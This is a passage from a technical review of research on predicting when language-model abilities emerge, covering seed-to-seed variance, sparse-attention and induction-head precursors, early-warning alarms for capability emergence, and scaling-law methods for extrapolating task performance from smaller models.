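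Another of Dong's experiments fits both explanations. Dong diluted a task with three kinds of filler: random tokens, a single easy skill, and a family of skills that the model never finished learning. Only the third produced a threshold. Dong concludes that the task's share of the training signal matters, not its share of the tokens. But random tokens contain nothing to learn and one easy skill takes up little capacity, so a theory based on capacity would also predict a threshold only for the third filler.

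### Skills that depend on other skills

Gu and colleagues and Michaud and colleagues treat the things a model learns as independent, so that frequency and model size determine when it learns each one. But complex reasoning probably depends on several other abilities. Applying a legal rule to a new case, for example, requires knowing the rule, following a long text and keeping track of who did what. If a model lacks one of these abilities, extra examples of legal reasoning may not help much.

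*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the quantisation model with a "domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another at equal intervals. The quantisation model predicts that loss falls more slowly with training steps than with model size, while the domino model predicts the same exponent for both. The paper finds the domino prediction closer to published scaling laws, but doesn't claim that the domino model fully describes scaling.

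*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) provides more direct evidence that order matters. It reviews studies in which language models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them, and in which broad training supplied the prerequisites for a narrow skill. So a domain's threshold can depend on text from outside it. If a model fails at legal reasoning because it can't yet follow long arguments, raising the share of legal text may not help, and removing other text to make room for it could make the problem worse.

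## Repeated runs: how much is chance, and how early a warning can come

Many of the jumps described so far come from one training run at each model size, so some of them could be luck. Researchers can measure luck by training the same model several times and changing only the seed. They rarely do, because every repeat costs as much as the original run. *Pythia* (2023) estimated that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million in compute, and the Pythia developers trained one model of each size instead. Repeats are still uncommon in comparisons of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, according to *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026).

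Repeated runs are also a good test of a precursor. If otherwise identical models acquire an ability at different times, a useful internal signal should predict which models will acquire it earlier.

### Stable averages, unstable abilities

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, varying only the starting weights. The table shows how much the models' final scores varied.

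| Benchmark | Mean score | Standard deviation (points) | Deviation as share of mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 70.1% | 0.12 | 0.2% |
| ARC-C (school science questions) | 39.7% | 0.87 | 2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4.1% | 0.52 | 13% |
| HumanEval (code) | 11.9% | 1.75 | 15% |

Luck had the largest effect relative to the score in mathematics and code, which these models had barely begun to learn. This is partly because HumanEval is a small test, on which a deviation of 1.75 points is only about three problems.

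On MMLU, all ten models still scored at chance. Madaan and colleagues then trained a single 13-billion-parameter model for longer, and its MMLU score jumped at about 800 billion tokens. Because this was only one run, we don't know how far that point would move with another seed.

Averaging over many tests hides most of the variation. Three 3-billion-parameter models in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. Scores on single benchmarks can vary more. Allen-Zhu (2025) reports in *Physics of Language Models* that randomness alone can change accuracy by 2% to 4% in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens.

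Two models with the same score can also give different answers. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, to bring the total to ten seeds per size. Accuracy hardly depended on the seed, except in two of the 410-million-parameter runs, where the loss spiked during training. But when models differed only in seed, their agreement on individual questions was about halfway between chance and perfect.

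Chance also affects some kinds of text more than others. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of models trained from five seeds at each of these sizes. The predictions became more similar on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but on rare words they ended training further apart than they had started. Late in training, predictions slowly converged again at the larger sizes, but not at the smallest. Legal text is full of rare terms, so ability in law may depend on the seed more than the average loss suggests.

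In grammar, most of the variation between seeds comes from a few badly learned rules. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 training configurations, using a learning score from 0 to 1. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020, but one gap in ten was above 0.160. The phenomena with large gaps tended to have low accuracy.

### Two clusters of outcomes

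Three or ten seeds are enough to estimate the spread of results, but not to show the shape of their distribution. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers with hundreds of seeds per size. In their main task, models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 seeds at each size, changing the size by varying either the number of layers or the number of attention heads per layer, each from 1 to 12.

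At many sizes, models trained with the same data and settings fell into two clusters. Some could add the longer numbers and others mostly couldn't. The clusters appeared abruptly, at three layers or at two heads per layer. Beyond that point, the share of successful models rose gradually with size. The most common result stayed low until success became more likely than failure, and then it jumped.

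Suppose successful models score 90%, failed ones score 5%, and the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. Averaged over many seeds, accuracy rises from 13.5% to 30.5%, 56% and 81.5%. A researcher who trains one model of each size sees only scores of 5% and 90%. About 71% of such series contain a single clean jump, which can fall between any two neighbouring sizes, and in about 25% the score drops at least once from one size to the next. Real series can also look smooth if the models all happen to succeed, or all happen to fail, and scores within that group improve with size.

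The size at which a single series of models jumps in performance is a poor estimate of the smallest model that can learn the task. Zhao and colleagues call that smallest size the minimum capacity, and it was well below the size at which most of their models succeeded. A similar effect can make scale look harmful. In a counting task with 250 seeds per size, mean accuracy first fell and then rose as the models got wider. It fell because fewer models succeeded, even though the successful ones improved throughout.

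All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the clusters. Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which changes smoothly as a model improves, and still found two clusters.

Training hundreds of large models would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues approximated repeated runs. They took two finished Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones. They then trained the models further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, using up to 80 different random replacements for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored close to zero. At 10% they split into one cluster near zero and another at 25% or more, and above 20% all scored about 25% or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter models were all in the upper cluster already at 10%.

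This is weaker evidence about large models than the seed counts suggest. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so the clusters mainly separate models that had learned to reply with a valid letter from models that hadn't. The larger models also trained on the data five times and the smaller ones twice, which could explain some of the difference between sizes. Every copy kept the lower layers of one original model, so the experiment can't measure how much chance affected the training of those layers.

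In the last experiment, a larger model made the outcome of a single run harder to predict. Models with three to six layers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit both of two rules. For "The dog that can't swim will bark", the correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary ("Will the dog that can't swim bark?"), while a simpler rule moves the first auxiliary. The models also had to copy other sentences, and in one mixture 90% of these had a structure that favours the correct rule. With three layers, all 80 seeds scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules give different questions, whereas with six layers most seeds scored 100% and some scored zero.

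Thresholds for memorised facts seem to depend much less on luck. In the biography experiments of Gu and colleagues, the standard deviation across seeds was only about 3 percentage points, even in the middle of the climb. A model can know 40% of 320,000 facts, but a procedure for adding long numbers tends to work or fail as a whole. Copying is more like addition. One in five of Dong's 70-million-parameter runs still failed at the lowest share of repeated passages where models of that size learned to copy.

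### Attention patterns that have to form first

Attention is a likely source of this luck. Each transformer layer contains several attention heads. For every token, a head divides a total weight of one among the tokens read so far and passes on information mainly from those with the most weight. The weights are nearly equal at the start of training, but many abilities need a sparse pattern, with most of the weight on one or two particular tokens.

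Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the moment when such patterns form, using the ten seeds of each Pythia size from 14 to 410 million parameters. They gave the models four prompts:

- repeating a string of characters
- completing a word that occurred earlier in the text
- continuing a numbered list
- working out which of two named people received something

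An ability counted as present once the correct next token was the most probable one. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to repeat the string, but some smaller models never did. Models of the same size trained from different seeds learned it at very different steps, though larger models learned it earlier on average. In each run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints.

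To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues took the checkpoint just before the jump and replaced only the attention weights of 16 heads with those from the checkpoint just after it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the rest of the model could already do the task once those heads attended to the right parts of the input.

The method can explain a jump but not forecast one, because it uses attention weights from a checkpoint that already has the ability. The results also depend on the prompt. When the researchers tried several copying prompts on the 410-million-parameter models, only seven of the ten seeds passed them all. In those seven, the important heads for any two prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for heads picked at random. The prompts therefore share part of the mechanism, but models don't learn to copy on every prompt at once.

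Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, explain mathematically why sparse attention takes so long and then appears so quickly. Their simplified model reads T random vectors, each with d numbers, and must apply a fixed transformation to one of them. It has to learn both which vector to look at and what to do with it. Let a be the extra attention on the right vector and w the progress on the transformation, both starting at zero. Early in training,

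dw/dt = (1 + a)/(T√d) and da/dt = w/(T√d)

At first w grows slowly, because the right vector gets only 1/T of the attention. Meanwhile a can't grow until w has, because attending to the right vector doesn't help until the model can use it. Then each speeds up the other. The solutions are w = sinh(t/(T√d)) and a = cosh(t/(T√d)) − 1. At t = 0.1T√d, w is 0.100 and a is only 0.005, so the rise in w is a precursor to the rise in a. The wait grows roughly in proportion to T√d, and it is B times shorter if the relevant vector appears B times in the text.

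Standard two-layer transformers followed the same pattern with different exponents. Their waiting time was proportional to d^1.29 × T^0.80 × B^−0.80, so doubling d made the wait 2.4 times as long, instead of the 1.4 times the simplified model predicts. The exponents also changed with the optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters), the architecture and the task, so a timing formula that fits one training recipe can't be assumed to hold for another.

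Baherwani and colleagues confirmed the role of text length by intervening on attention. They trained models to predict a row of cells in which each cell depends only on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. Models took longer to start improving when the rows were longer, and with 512 cells none made any progress in 10,000 steps. When they added a bias towards the right cells to the attention weights, the wait fell to about 100 steps at every length they tested. Models with more attention heads also learned better, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the pattern. This would explain why larger models succeed earlier and more often. The results also suggest that abilities that connect distant passages, as in a long contract, will appear later than those that need only nearby words.

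### Induction heads and the head that comes before them

To forecast an ability, researchers need to know one of its parts and watch that part form. The best-understood case is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, an induction head attends to the token that followed the first "Ada" and raises the probability of "Lovelace".

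The induction head can find that token only with help from an earlier layer. There, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and stores which token that was. The first "Lovelace" is then marked as coming after "Ada", and the induction head can search for this. A single-layer model has no earlier layer to do the first step. In deeper models, the previous-token head has to form before the induction head works, which makes it a natural precursor.

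One can estimate when induction heads will form even before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted the formula

steps = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. Predicted and observed times correlated at 0.986 (in tokens), and three seeds gave similar results. Model size had no significant effect. That seems to conflict with Baherwani and colleagues, who found that larger models learn earlier, but the two studies measured different things. Aoyama and colleagues timed the start of the attention pattern, while Baherwani and colleagues timed the first correct answer to a particular prompt, which may need much more than one pattern.

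Copying also has to help predict the training data. Aoyama and colleagues varied how often a token reappears within a sequence and how reliably the same token follows it. If one token in ten is a reappearance, their fitted boundary requires the same token to follow about 37% of the time. If one in a hundred is, the requirement rises to about 89%.

### Thirty forecasts and a loss curve that comes too late

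A formula based only on the training settings predicts that an ability will emerge at the same step for every seed. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings to try to predict the differences between seeds. The training data was an artificial language in which earlier sequences often reappear. Howe counted the ability as present when a measure of copying passed 2 nats at two evaluations in a row, which happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the run.

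The forecasting rule raises an alarm when the highest score among the first layer's previous-token heads reaches 0.10. The alarms came in almost the same order as the models learned to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would mean the same order). The median lead time between the alarm and the model learning to copy was 975 steps, or about 15% of the training up to when it learned.

Howe used 15 of the 30 runs to turn the alarms into prediction intervals. He predicted that each model would take 975 steps after its alarm to learn to copy, and measured the errors. With so few runs and a target of 90% coverage, the standard method uses the largest error as the margin, which gave an interval of 150 steps either side. All 15 remaining runs fell inside their intervals. Always predicting the midpoint of the observed range would have given errors of up to 875 steps, but that forecast would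 have been available before training began.

The training loss ranked the runs just as well. Howe chose the best possible loss threshold with hindsight, and the order in which runs crossed it also had a correlation of 0.977. But the loss gave little warning. Its median lead was only 50 steps, and in the worst case it crossed the threshold 25 steps after the ability had appeared. Much of the artificial language consists of repeats, so the loss drops when the model starts to copy them. The drop is a result of the new ability, whereas the previous-token head is one of its causes.

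We therefore have to report a forecast's lead time as well as its accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues met the same problem at a larger scale. They summarised each run's parameters as a sequence of states and used it to predict which of the ten 410-million-parameter models would end with low accuracy. The fit was almost perfect (R² = 0.99), but two of the ten runs were clear outliers, so the result mainly shows that the method can tell those two from the rest. The method also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

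### False alarms and the trap language

The early collapse in effective rank is a poor precursor because it also occurs in models that never learn the task. Howe checked his previous-token rule for such false alarms on 15 models built so that they couldn't learn to copy. Ten were trained on the same language without repeats, so there was nothing to copy, and five had only one layer, which is too few to form an induction head. The rule gave no false alarms in any of them.

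Howe suspected that the first language had been too easy a test of the rule, because a previous-token head was useful there only for copying. So he designed a second language in which the next token depends on the previous token as well as the current one. Previous-token heads help with ordinary prediction there, even in a model that can't learn to copy. The rule gave a false alarm in all ten such models.

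The repaired rule requires a strong previous-token score and some early sign of copying in the model's predictions, both at the same evaluation. The table compares the rules.

| Signal | Language | Rank correlation | Median lead (steps) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | First | 0.977 | 50 | – |
| Previous-token head | First | 0.977 | 975 | 0 of 15 |
| Previous-token head | Second | – | – | 10 of 10 |
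| Head and early copying | Second | 1.000 | 1,900 | 0 of 10 |

Early copying alone wouldn't have been enough, because in the first language it had no relation to when the full ability arrived (a correlation of −0.03). Across all his experiments, Howe counts no false alarms in 33 blocked models when the rule suits the language. With only 33 models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%.

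Tests on blocked models also revealed that a more general signal, which had looked much better, was unreliable. Howe had found it in earlier experiments on grokking, where a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. The signal came from a probe that needed no knowledge of the task, and it seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. On new runs the probe raised false alarms, and it turned out to have been detecting mainly the changes Howe had made to the training, not the coming ability.

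### Why the forecast needs recalibration

Howe fixed the rule, including the interval of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, before applying it to new conditions. In wider models with fewer repeats in the text, all ten runs fell inside the interval. With a new artificial language of the first kind, nine of ten did.

This success depended partly on which settings had changed. When Howe halved the learning rate, the gap between alarm and ability became 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. A fixed interval of about 975 steps would have failed in both cases. The ratio of the alarm time to the ability time stayed roughly constant, with a median of 0.843 and a range of 0.739 to 0.898 across 80 runs. The new rule predicts that the ability will appear at 1.19 times the alarm time, with an interval from 1.11 to 1.36 times. That interval covered all five runs at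 another learning rate.

The more general, proportional rule is also much less precise. In the original 30 runs, a typical alarm came at about step 5,500, where the rule gives an interval nearly 1,400 steps wide. The fixed interval was 300 steps wide, and the 30 runs themselves spanned only 1,750 steps. Within a familiar recipe, the proportional rule therefore adds little to the usual date. It is most useful when the recipe has changed and there is no usual date yet, and a developer who wants narrow intervals has to repeat the calibration runs.

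The grokking experiments show how badly a monitor can fail without this. A monitor that combined several signals gave 10,400 steps of warning on familiar runs, with few false alarms. When Howe changed the training method, it no longer gave advance warning, because it relied on background signals that the new method had altered. A simpler probe that tested directly for the relevant structure still gave a warning but was more prone to false alarms.

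### From copying to law, and from two layers to a frontier model

A forecast for another domain would need its own precursor. Researchers know which attention heads form before a model learns to copy, but nobody has identified an equivalent for applying a legal rule to a new case. "Law" is also too broad to forecast as one ability, since it covers recalling statutes, following long arguments and comparing cases, and each could depend on different parts of the model that form at different times. A developer would have to choose one of these skills, define a test for it and find out how models perform it.

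The developer would then need models that can't learn it, and could train small models on the usual mixture without the relevant legal text to check that the alarm doesn't go off. The second artificial language shows why this check matters. A head that looks back to a definition many pages earlier could help with both contracts and computer code, so it might form in a model that never learns to interpret a contract. Copying is an unusually convenient case because repeats are easy to remove from an artificial language. It would be harder to remove everything that teaches legal reasoning from web text.

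Evidence from real language models supports the order of events but not the precision of the forecasts. Howe examined five series of Pythia models and two generations of OLMo, and in all of them the previous-token head formed before the model could copy. In Pythia, the head was present at step 512, with no sign of induction, and the models could copy by about step 1,000. The formula of Aoyama and colleagues puts the start of induction at about step 390, so even with a correlation of 0.986, a forecast for a single case can still be well off. In OLMo-2, the next public checkpoint after the one with only the previous-token head comes 20 billion tokens later, which is far too large a gap to measure a lead time.

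Howe ran the experiments on one consumer graphics card. A frontier developer trains only one model of the largest size, so it lacks the 30 seeds needed to calibrate an interval and usually has no blocked copies for counting false alarms. Developers could use small models for both purposes, but only if the proportion of 0.84 holds for larger models and other abilities. Howe has tested the proportion only on induction and can't yet explain its value.

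Even a reliable alarm of this kind would come late in the run. If an ability appeared after 10 trillion tokens, the alarm would sound at about 8.4 trillion. The developer could still prepare safety tests, change the data mixture or extend training, but would have had to choose the model's size before training began.

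## Forecasting across model sizes: the record so far

Developers have to rely on forecasts from smaller models to choose a model's size. These forecasts work well for average loss. *InfoLaw* (2026) predicted validation loss for data mixtures and model sizes left out of its fit, up to 7 billion parameters, with an average error of 0.15% and a maximum error of 0.96%.

Abilities are harder to forecast. Researchers have predicted some of them accurately, but mostly when the target model used only a few times as much compute as the pilot models, or when other models already had the ability. No published test seems to compare forecasts for law with forecasts for mathematics.

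### Jumps that come from the scoring

In 2022 Wei and colleagues wrote that nobody could predict emergent abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. A year later Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the jumps in performance come from how researchers score the answers. As *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises their argument, all-or-nothing scores jump even though the probabilities of the correct tokens rise smoothly.

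Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If the model gives each correct token probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p²⁰.

| Probability per token | Loss per token (nats) | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 82% |

Between the first and third rows, the probability per token rises by less than a fifth but the score rises 31-fold. On a 100-question test, the weakest model would get about one right and seem to lack the ability.

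This explains jumps on tasks with long answers that must match exactly. The effect is much smaller for short answers. With four-token answers, the first three rows would give 41%, 66% and 81%, a gradual increase.

Scoring explains even less on MMLU, where the model picks one of four letters. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, measured the probability of the correct letter, which can change smoothly. It still stayed at chance level for a long stretch of training before rising. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found the same on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions. The invented biographies of Gu and colleagues are another exception, since the jump also appeared in the validation loss.

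A smooth metric can also show progress where there is none. Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities for the four options, so lower is better. A model that always puts full probability on one letter scores 1.5 on average, and one that gives each letter 25% scores 0.75. A model can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 just by becoming less confident, without knowing any answers. In Du and colleagues' experiments, the Brier score fell before the jump but stayed at or above 0.75 until the jump began.

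Loss also doesn't show whether the correct token ranks first. A correct token with a probability of 0.30 is the model's top choice if no other token exceeds 0.20, but not if another has 0.35. The loss is the same in both cases. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (Yue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often the correct token is among the model's top choices. It fits a scaling law to this measure and uses the law to explain abilities that appear suddenly.

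Even where the scoring method explains a jump in performance, a user who needs the whole answer to be right still sees a jump. A smooth metric is useful to developers only if they can extrapolate it to a larger model and then convert the result back into the score that matters.

### Counting rare successes

One way to forecast emergent abilities is to measure success rates far below 1%. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had models answer each question repeatedly until one or two answers passed, with a limit of about 100,000 attempts. They estimated the success rate by dividing passes by attempts, and found that even small models often had a rate above zero.

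Their formula for extrapolating this rate starts from the loss. Suppose the loss on every token of the correct answer falls towards zero as the same power of model size N. Adding up the losses and converting the total into a probability gives

P = exp(−cN^−α), or ln(−ln P) = ln c − α ln N

The second form is a straight line in ln N, so a few small models are enough to fit it. Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and one on code mixed with other text. They fitted lines to the results of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and forecast the results of the largest, using either one line for the whole test or a separate line for each question. For questions that the small models almost never passed, the per-question method also used the loss on the reference answer.

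| Test | Actual success rate | One line for the test | One line per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems (HumanEval), code series | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| Python problems (HumanEval), mixed series | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Working out dates, mixed series | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Guessing films from emoji, mixed series | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The forecast in the first row differs from the actual value by only 0.05%. That must be partly luck, since each question's estimate is based on one or two passes. The emoji forecast in the last column is 19% too high. The forecasts also extrapolate only a short distance in compute. At the 20 tokens per parameter that Hu and colleagues used, the 2.4-billion-parameter model took only 2.6 times the compute of the largest pilot.

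Success rose faster than the straight line predicted on at least five of eight tasks in which models had to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. Hu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence, and they could fit it afterwards but not predict it.

Hu and colleagues prove that a chain of reasoning steps can't produce this acceleration if each step follows the straight-line law. The hardest step increasingly limits the result, so progress slows relative to the line. Acceleration can occur if a model has two circuits that can each do the task and the better one decides the answer. Suppose −ln P, where P is the probability of success, is 5N^−0.1 for one circuit and 10N^−0.5 for the other, with N in billions of parameters. At 1 billion parameters, the first succeeds 0.7% of the time and the second 0.005%. A developer who fits a curve to models up to that size sees only the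 first circuit's trend and forecasts a 4% success rate at 100 billion, where the second circuit would succeed 37% of the time. Hu and colleagues concede they have tested this explanation only superficially.

The method also needs tasks that are almost impossible to pass by guessing. On a four-option test, a model gets 25% by chance, which hides any rare successes.

### From compute to loss to accuracy

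For multiple-choice tests, researchers often forecast in two stages, first predicting the loss on the correct answers and then converting it into accuracy. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, applied this procedure to MMLU after training 255 models, 85 on each of three text collections:

1. At each of several budgets between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP, they trained models of different sizes and picked the compute-optimal one.
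2. They fitted a power law from compute to the loss of these compute-optimal models on MMLU.
3. They fitted an S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy, adding an 8-billion-parameter model of their own.
4. They compared the curve with OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, which they had left out of the fit.

Loss followed compute closely in the paper's own models, and the outside models fell on the same curve relating loss to accuracy. This is good evidence for the second stage, which predicts accuracy from loss, but weaker evidence for the whole forecast, because the outside models' loss was measured rather than predicted. The 8-billion-parameter model also matters, because a developer with only the small models would have had little idea where the S-curve bends upwards.

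The format of a multiple-choice test affects how well compute predicts a model's loss on it. When models answered with just a letter, compute explained 28% of the variation in loss, and the best accuracy was 82.0%. When researchers scored the text of each option instead, compute explained 68%, but the best accuracy fell to 57.7%. Held and colleagues showed the model all the options and scored the letter and text together. Compute then explained 61% of the variation, and the best accuracy was 81.3%.

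### A threshold in the loss

Some abilities appear when training loss falls to a particular level, whatever the size of the model. Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text and tested them at regular intervals during training. When they plotted scores against training loss, the scores of all three models followed the same curve on each of 12 tests.

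Scores improved from the beginning on eight tests, including general-knowledge questions and reading comprehension. On the other four, which were MMLU, the Chinese exam set C-Eval, and the GSM8K school mathematics problems in English and Chinese, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

If the threshold is η and the number of training tokens is fixed, a developer can work out the model size that reaches it. With L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss of an infinitely large model, the ability appears at

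N = N₀ (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

The threshold η is hard to find. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, with up to 6 billion parameters, on up to 500 billion tokens. All of them stayed close to chance on the four tests, so a developer with only these models wouldn't have known that a threshold existed or where it was. A threshold from an earlier project may not apply to a new one, because loss values depend on the training text and on how the model splits text into tokens.

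School mathematics and exam questions shared a threshold here, which is some evidence against separate thresholds for each domain. But two of the four tests use versions of the same problems, and MMLU averages 57 subjects, so law could reach its threshold at a different loss from chemistry without an obvious second jump in the average.

### Making the jump appear early

Snell and colleagues tried to locate a threshold before any model had crossed it. Their method relies on fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of one task. Fine-tuned models start to improve on the task at a higher loss than models that see only a few examples in the prompt, and more fine-tuning data shifts this point to still weaker models.

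To make a forecast, they fine-tune checkpoints of a small model on different amounts of task data. They describe accuracy as a line that is flat down to a loss E and then rises as the loss falls further. The bend moves with the number of fine-tuning examples D according to

E(D) = k (log D)^α + C

Once k, α and C are fitted, setting D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which a model should start to succeed without fine-tuning.

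They fitted the formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and compared the forecasts with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. All four were within 0.1 nats of the true bend. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early the forecast still worked:

| Test | Compute needed for the ability, relative to the best model in the fit |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
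| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

An error of 0.1 nats can mean a large error in model size. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues forecast when Llama 2 would start to solve APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which even its 70-billion-parameter version scored 0.16%. They put the threshold about 0.15 nats below that model's loss and converted this to 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. At that rate, 0.1 nats corresponds to nearly a threefold difference in size. Many of their errors on the four tests were well below 0.1 nats, but a forecast that was off by close to 0.1 nats would be of little use for choosing a model size.

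Nobody can check the APPS forecast without a larger Llama 2 trained on the same data. A more practical test compared two OpenLLaMA series that differed only in their training text. The method correctly predicted which series would improve on MMLU first, so it may help a developer choose between data mixtures.

Snell and colleagues point out that the lead is short compared with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which spanned a factor of about 1,000 in compute. But OpenAI was predicting further progress in abilities its smaller models already had. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), the company never disclosed its method and acknowledged that some abilities remained unpredictable.

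### Shared skills across public models

A developer can also learn from models that other companies have trained. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on eight benchmarks and applied principal component analysis. The first component, which is roughly general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%. The second component emphasises mathematics and code, and the third is mainly programming.

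Within each model family, the first component rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute, but the relationship between the components and performance on a new task is the same for all of them. Ruan and colleagues describe this relationship with an S-shaped curve.

They tested the approach on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: subtracting three-digit numbers, multiplying two-digit numbers, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the last two, they fitted the forecast to results from 47 models with no more compute than Llama-2-7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP), then predicted the performance of 30 stronger models. For arithmetic they lowered the limit to a quarter of that, because too many of the weaker models already had nearly perfect scores. The forecasts were accurate on all four tasks and much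 better than forecasts from compute alone.

"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" presented its fitted formulas in May 2024, ahead of new model releases. By September the formulas had also worked for 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. With so many models, the supposed jumps in ability turned out to be steep but continuous curves. A sample of five models spread over several orders of magnitude can easily miss the steep part of a curve, which then looks like a break.

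This is the longest successful extrapolation with a published method, but it predicted one ability of existing models from their other abilities. Ruan and colleagues calculated the three components for each strong model from its own benchmark scores. For an untrained model, which has no scores yet, a developer would first have to predict the components from compute, which adds a source of error.

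### How many tasks follow a trend

Successful forecasts of a few tests don't show how often forecasting works. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked whether scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues improved smoothly as validation loss fell. Only 18 (39%) did. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, fluctuated widely or showed no trend.

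A model's loss depends on which text researchers use to measure it. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama. On a conversational question-answering test, RedPajama looked like the better training data at a given loss when the loss was measured on C4, but C4 looked better when it was measured on computer code. A developer could therefore choose a different training mixture depending on the validation text.

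Some irregular trends may come from flaws in the experiment. CommonsenseQA scores went up and down in the study by Gadre and colleagues but followed a clean trend in another study that used a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study because the models in that study covered too narrow a range of losses. Held and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to prompts and metrics, and their MMLU results support this. Nobody appears to have rerun all 46 tasks with better prompts to see how many of the 28 unpredictable ones become predictable.

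Averaging over tasks also makes the trend smoother. Gadre and colleagues found that the average error over many tasks follows a power law in perplexity, the exponential of the loss. But most of the individual tasks had no reliable trend, so the average can be a poor guide for planning around any one task.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a sequel involving two members of the same team, is more optimistic about loss. The researchers attribute many failed scaling laws to poorly chosen hyperparameters. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions at 268 million. With 4 random hyperparameter settings per model size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models need this much searching because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9%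 of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

The search takes relatively little compute. Lourie and colleagues estimate that one run with 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million, so 256 of the smallest runs use less than half a per cent of that amount. But even well-tuned laws become unreliable far from the data. When Lourie and colleagues fitted several laws to separate samples of 128 runs, the predictions agreed near the pilot runs but diverged farther away, because each sample gave a different estimate of the loss that no amount of scale can remove.

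The sequel also relies on an earlier finding that models with equal loss have equal abilities, and stresses that this holds only while the training data stays the same. Pilot runs are therefore more reliable for comparing architectures than for comparing data mixtures, which seriously limits their use to a developer deciding how much legal text to include. The sequel restores confidence in small-scale forecasts of loss, but it does not change the 39% figure for individual tasks.

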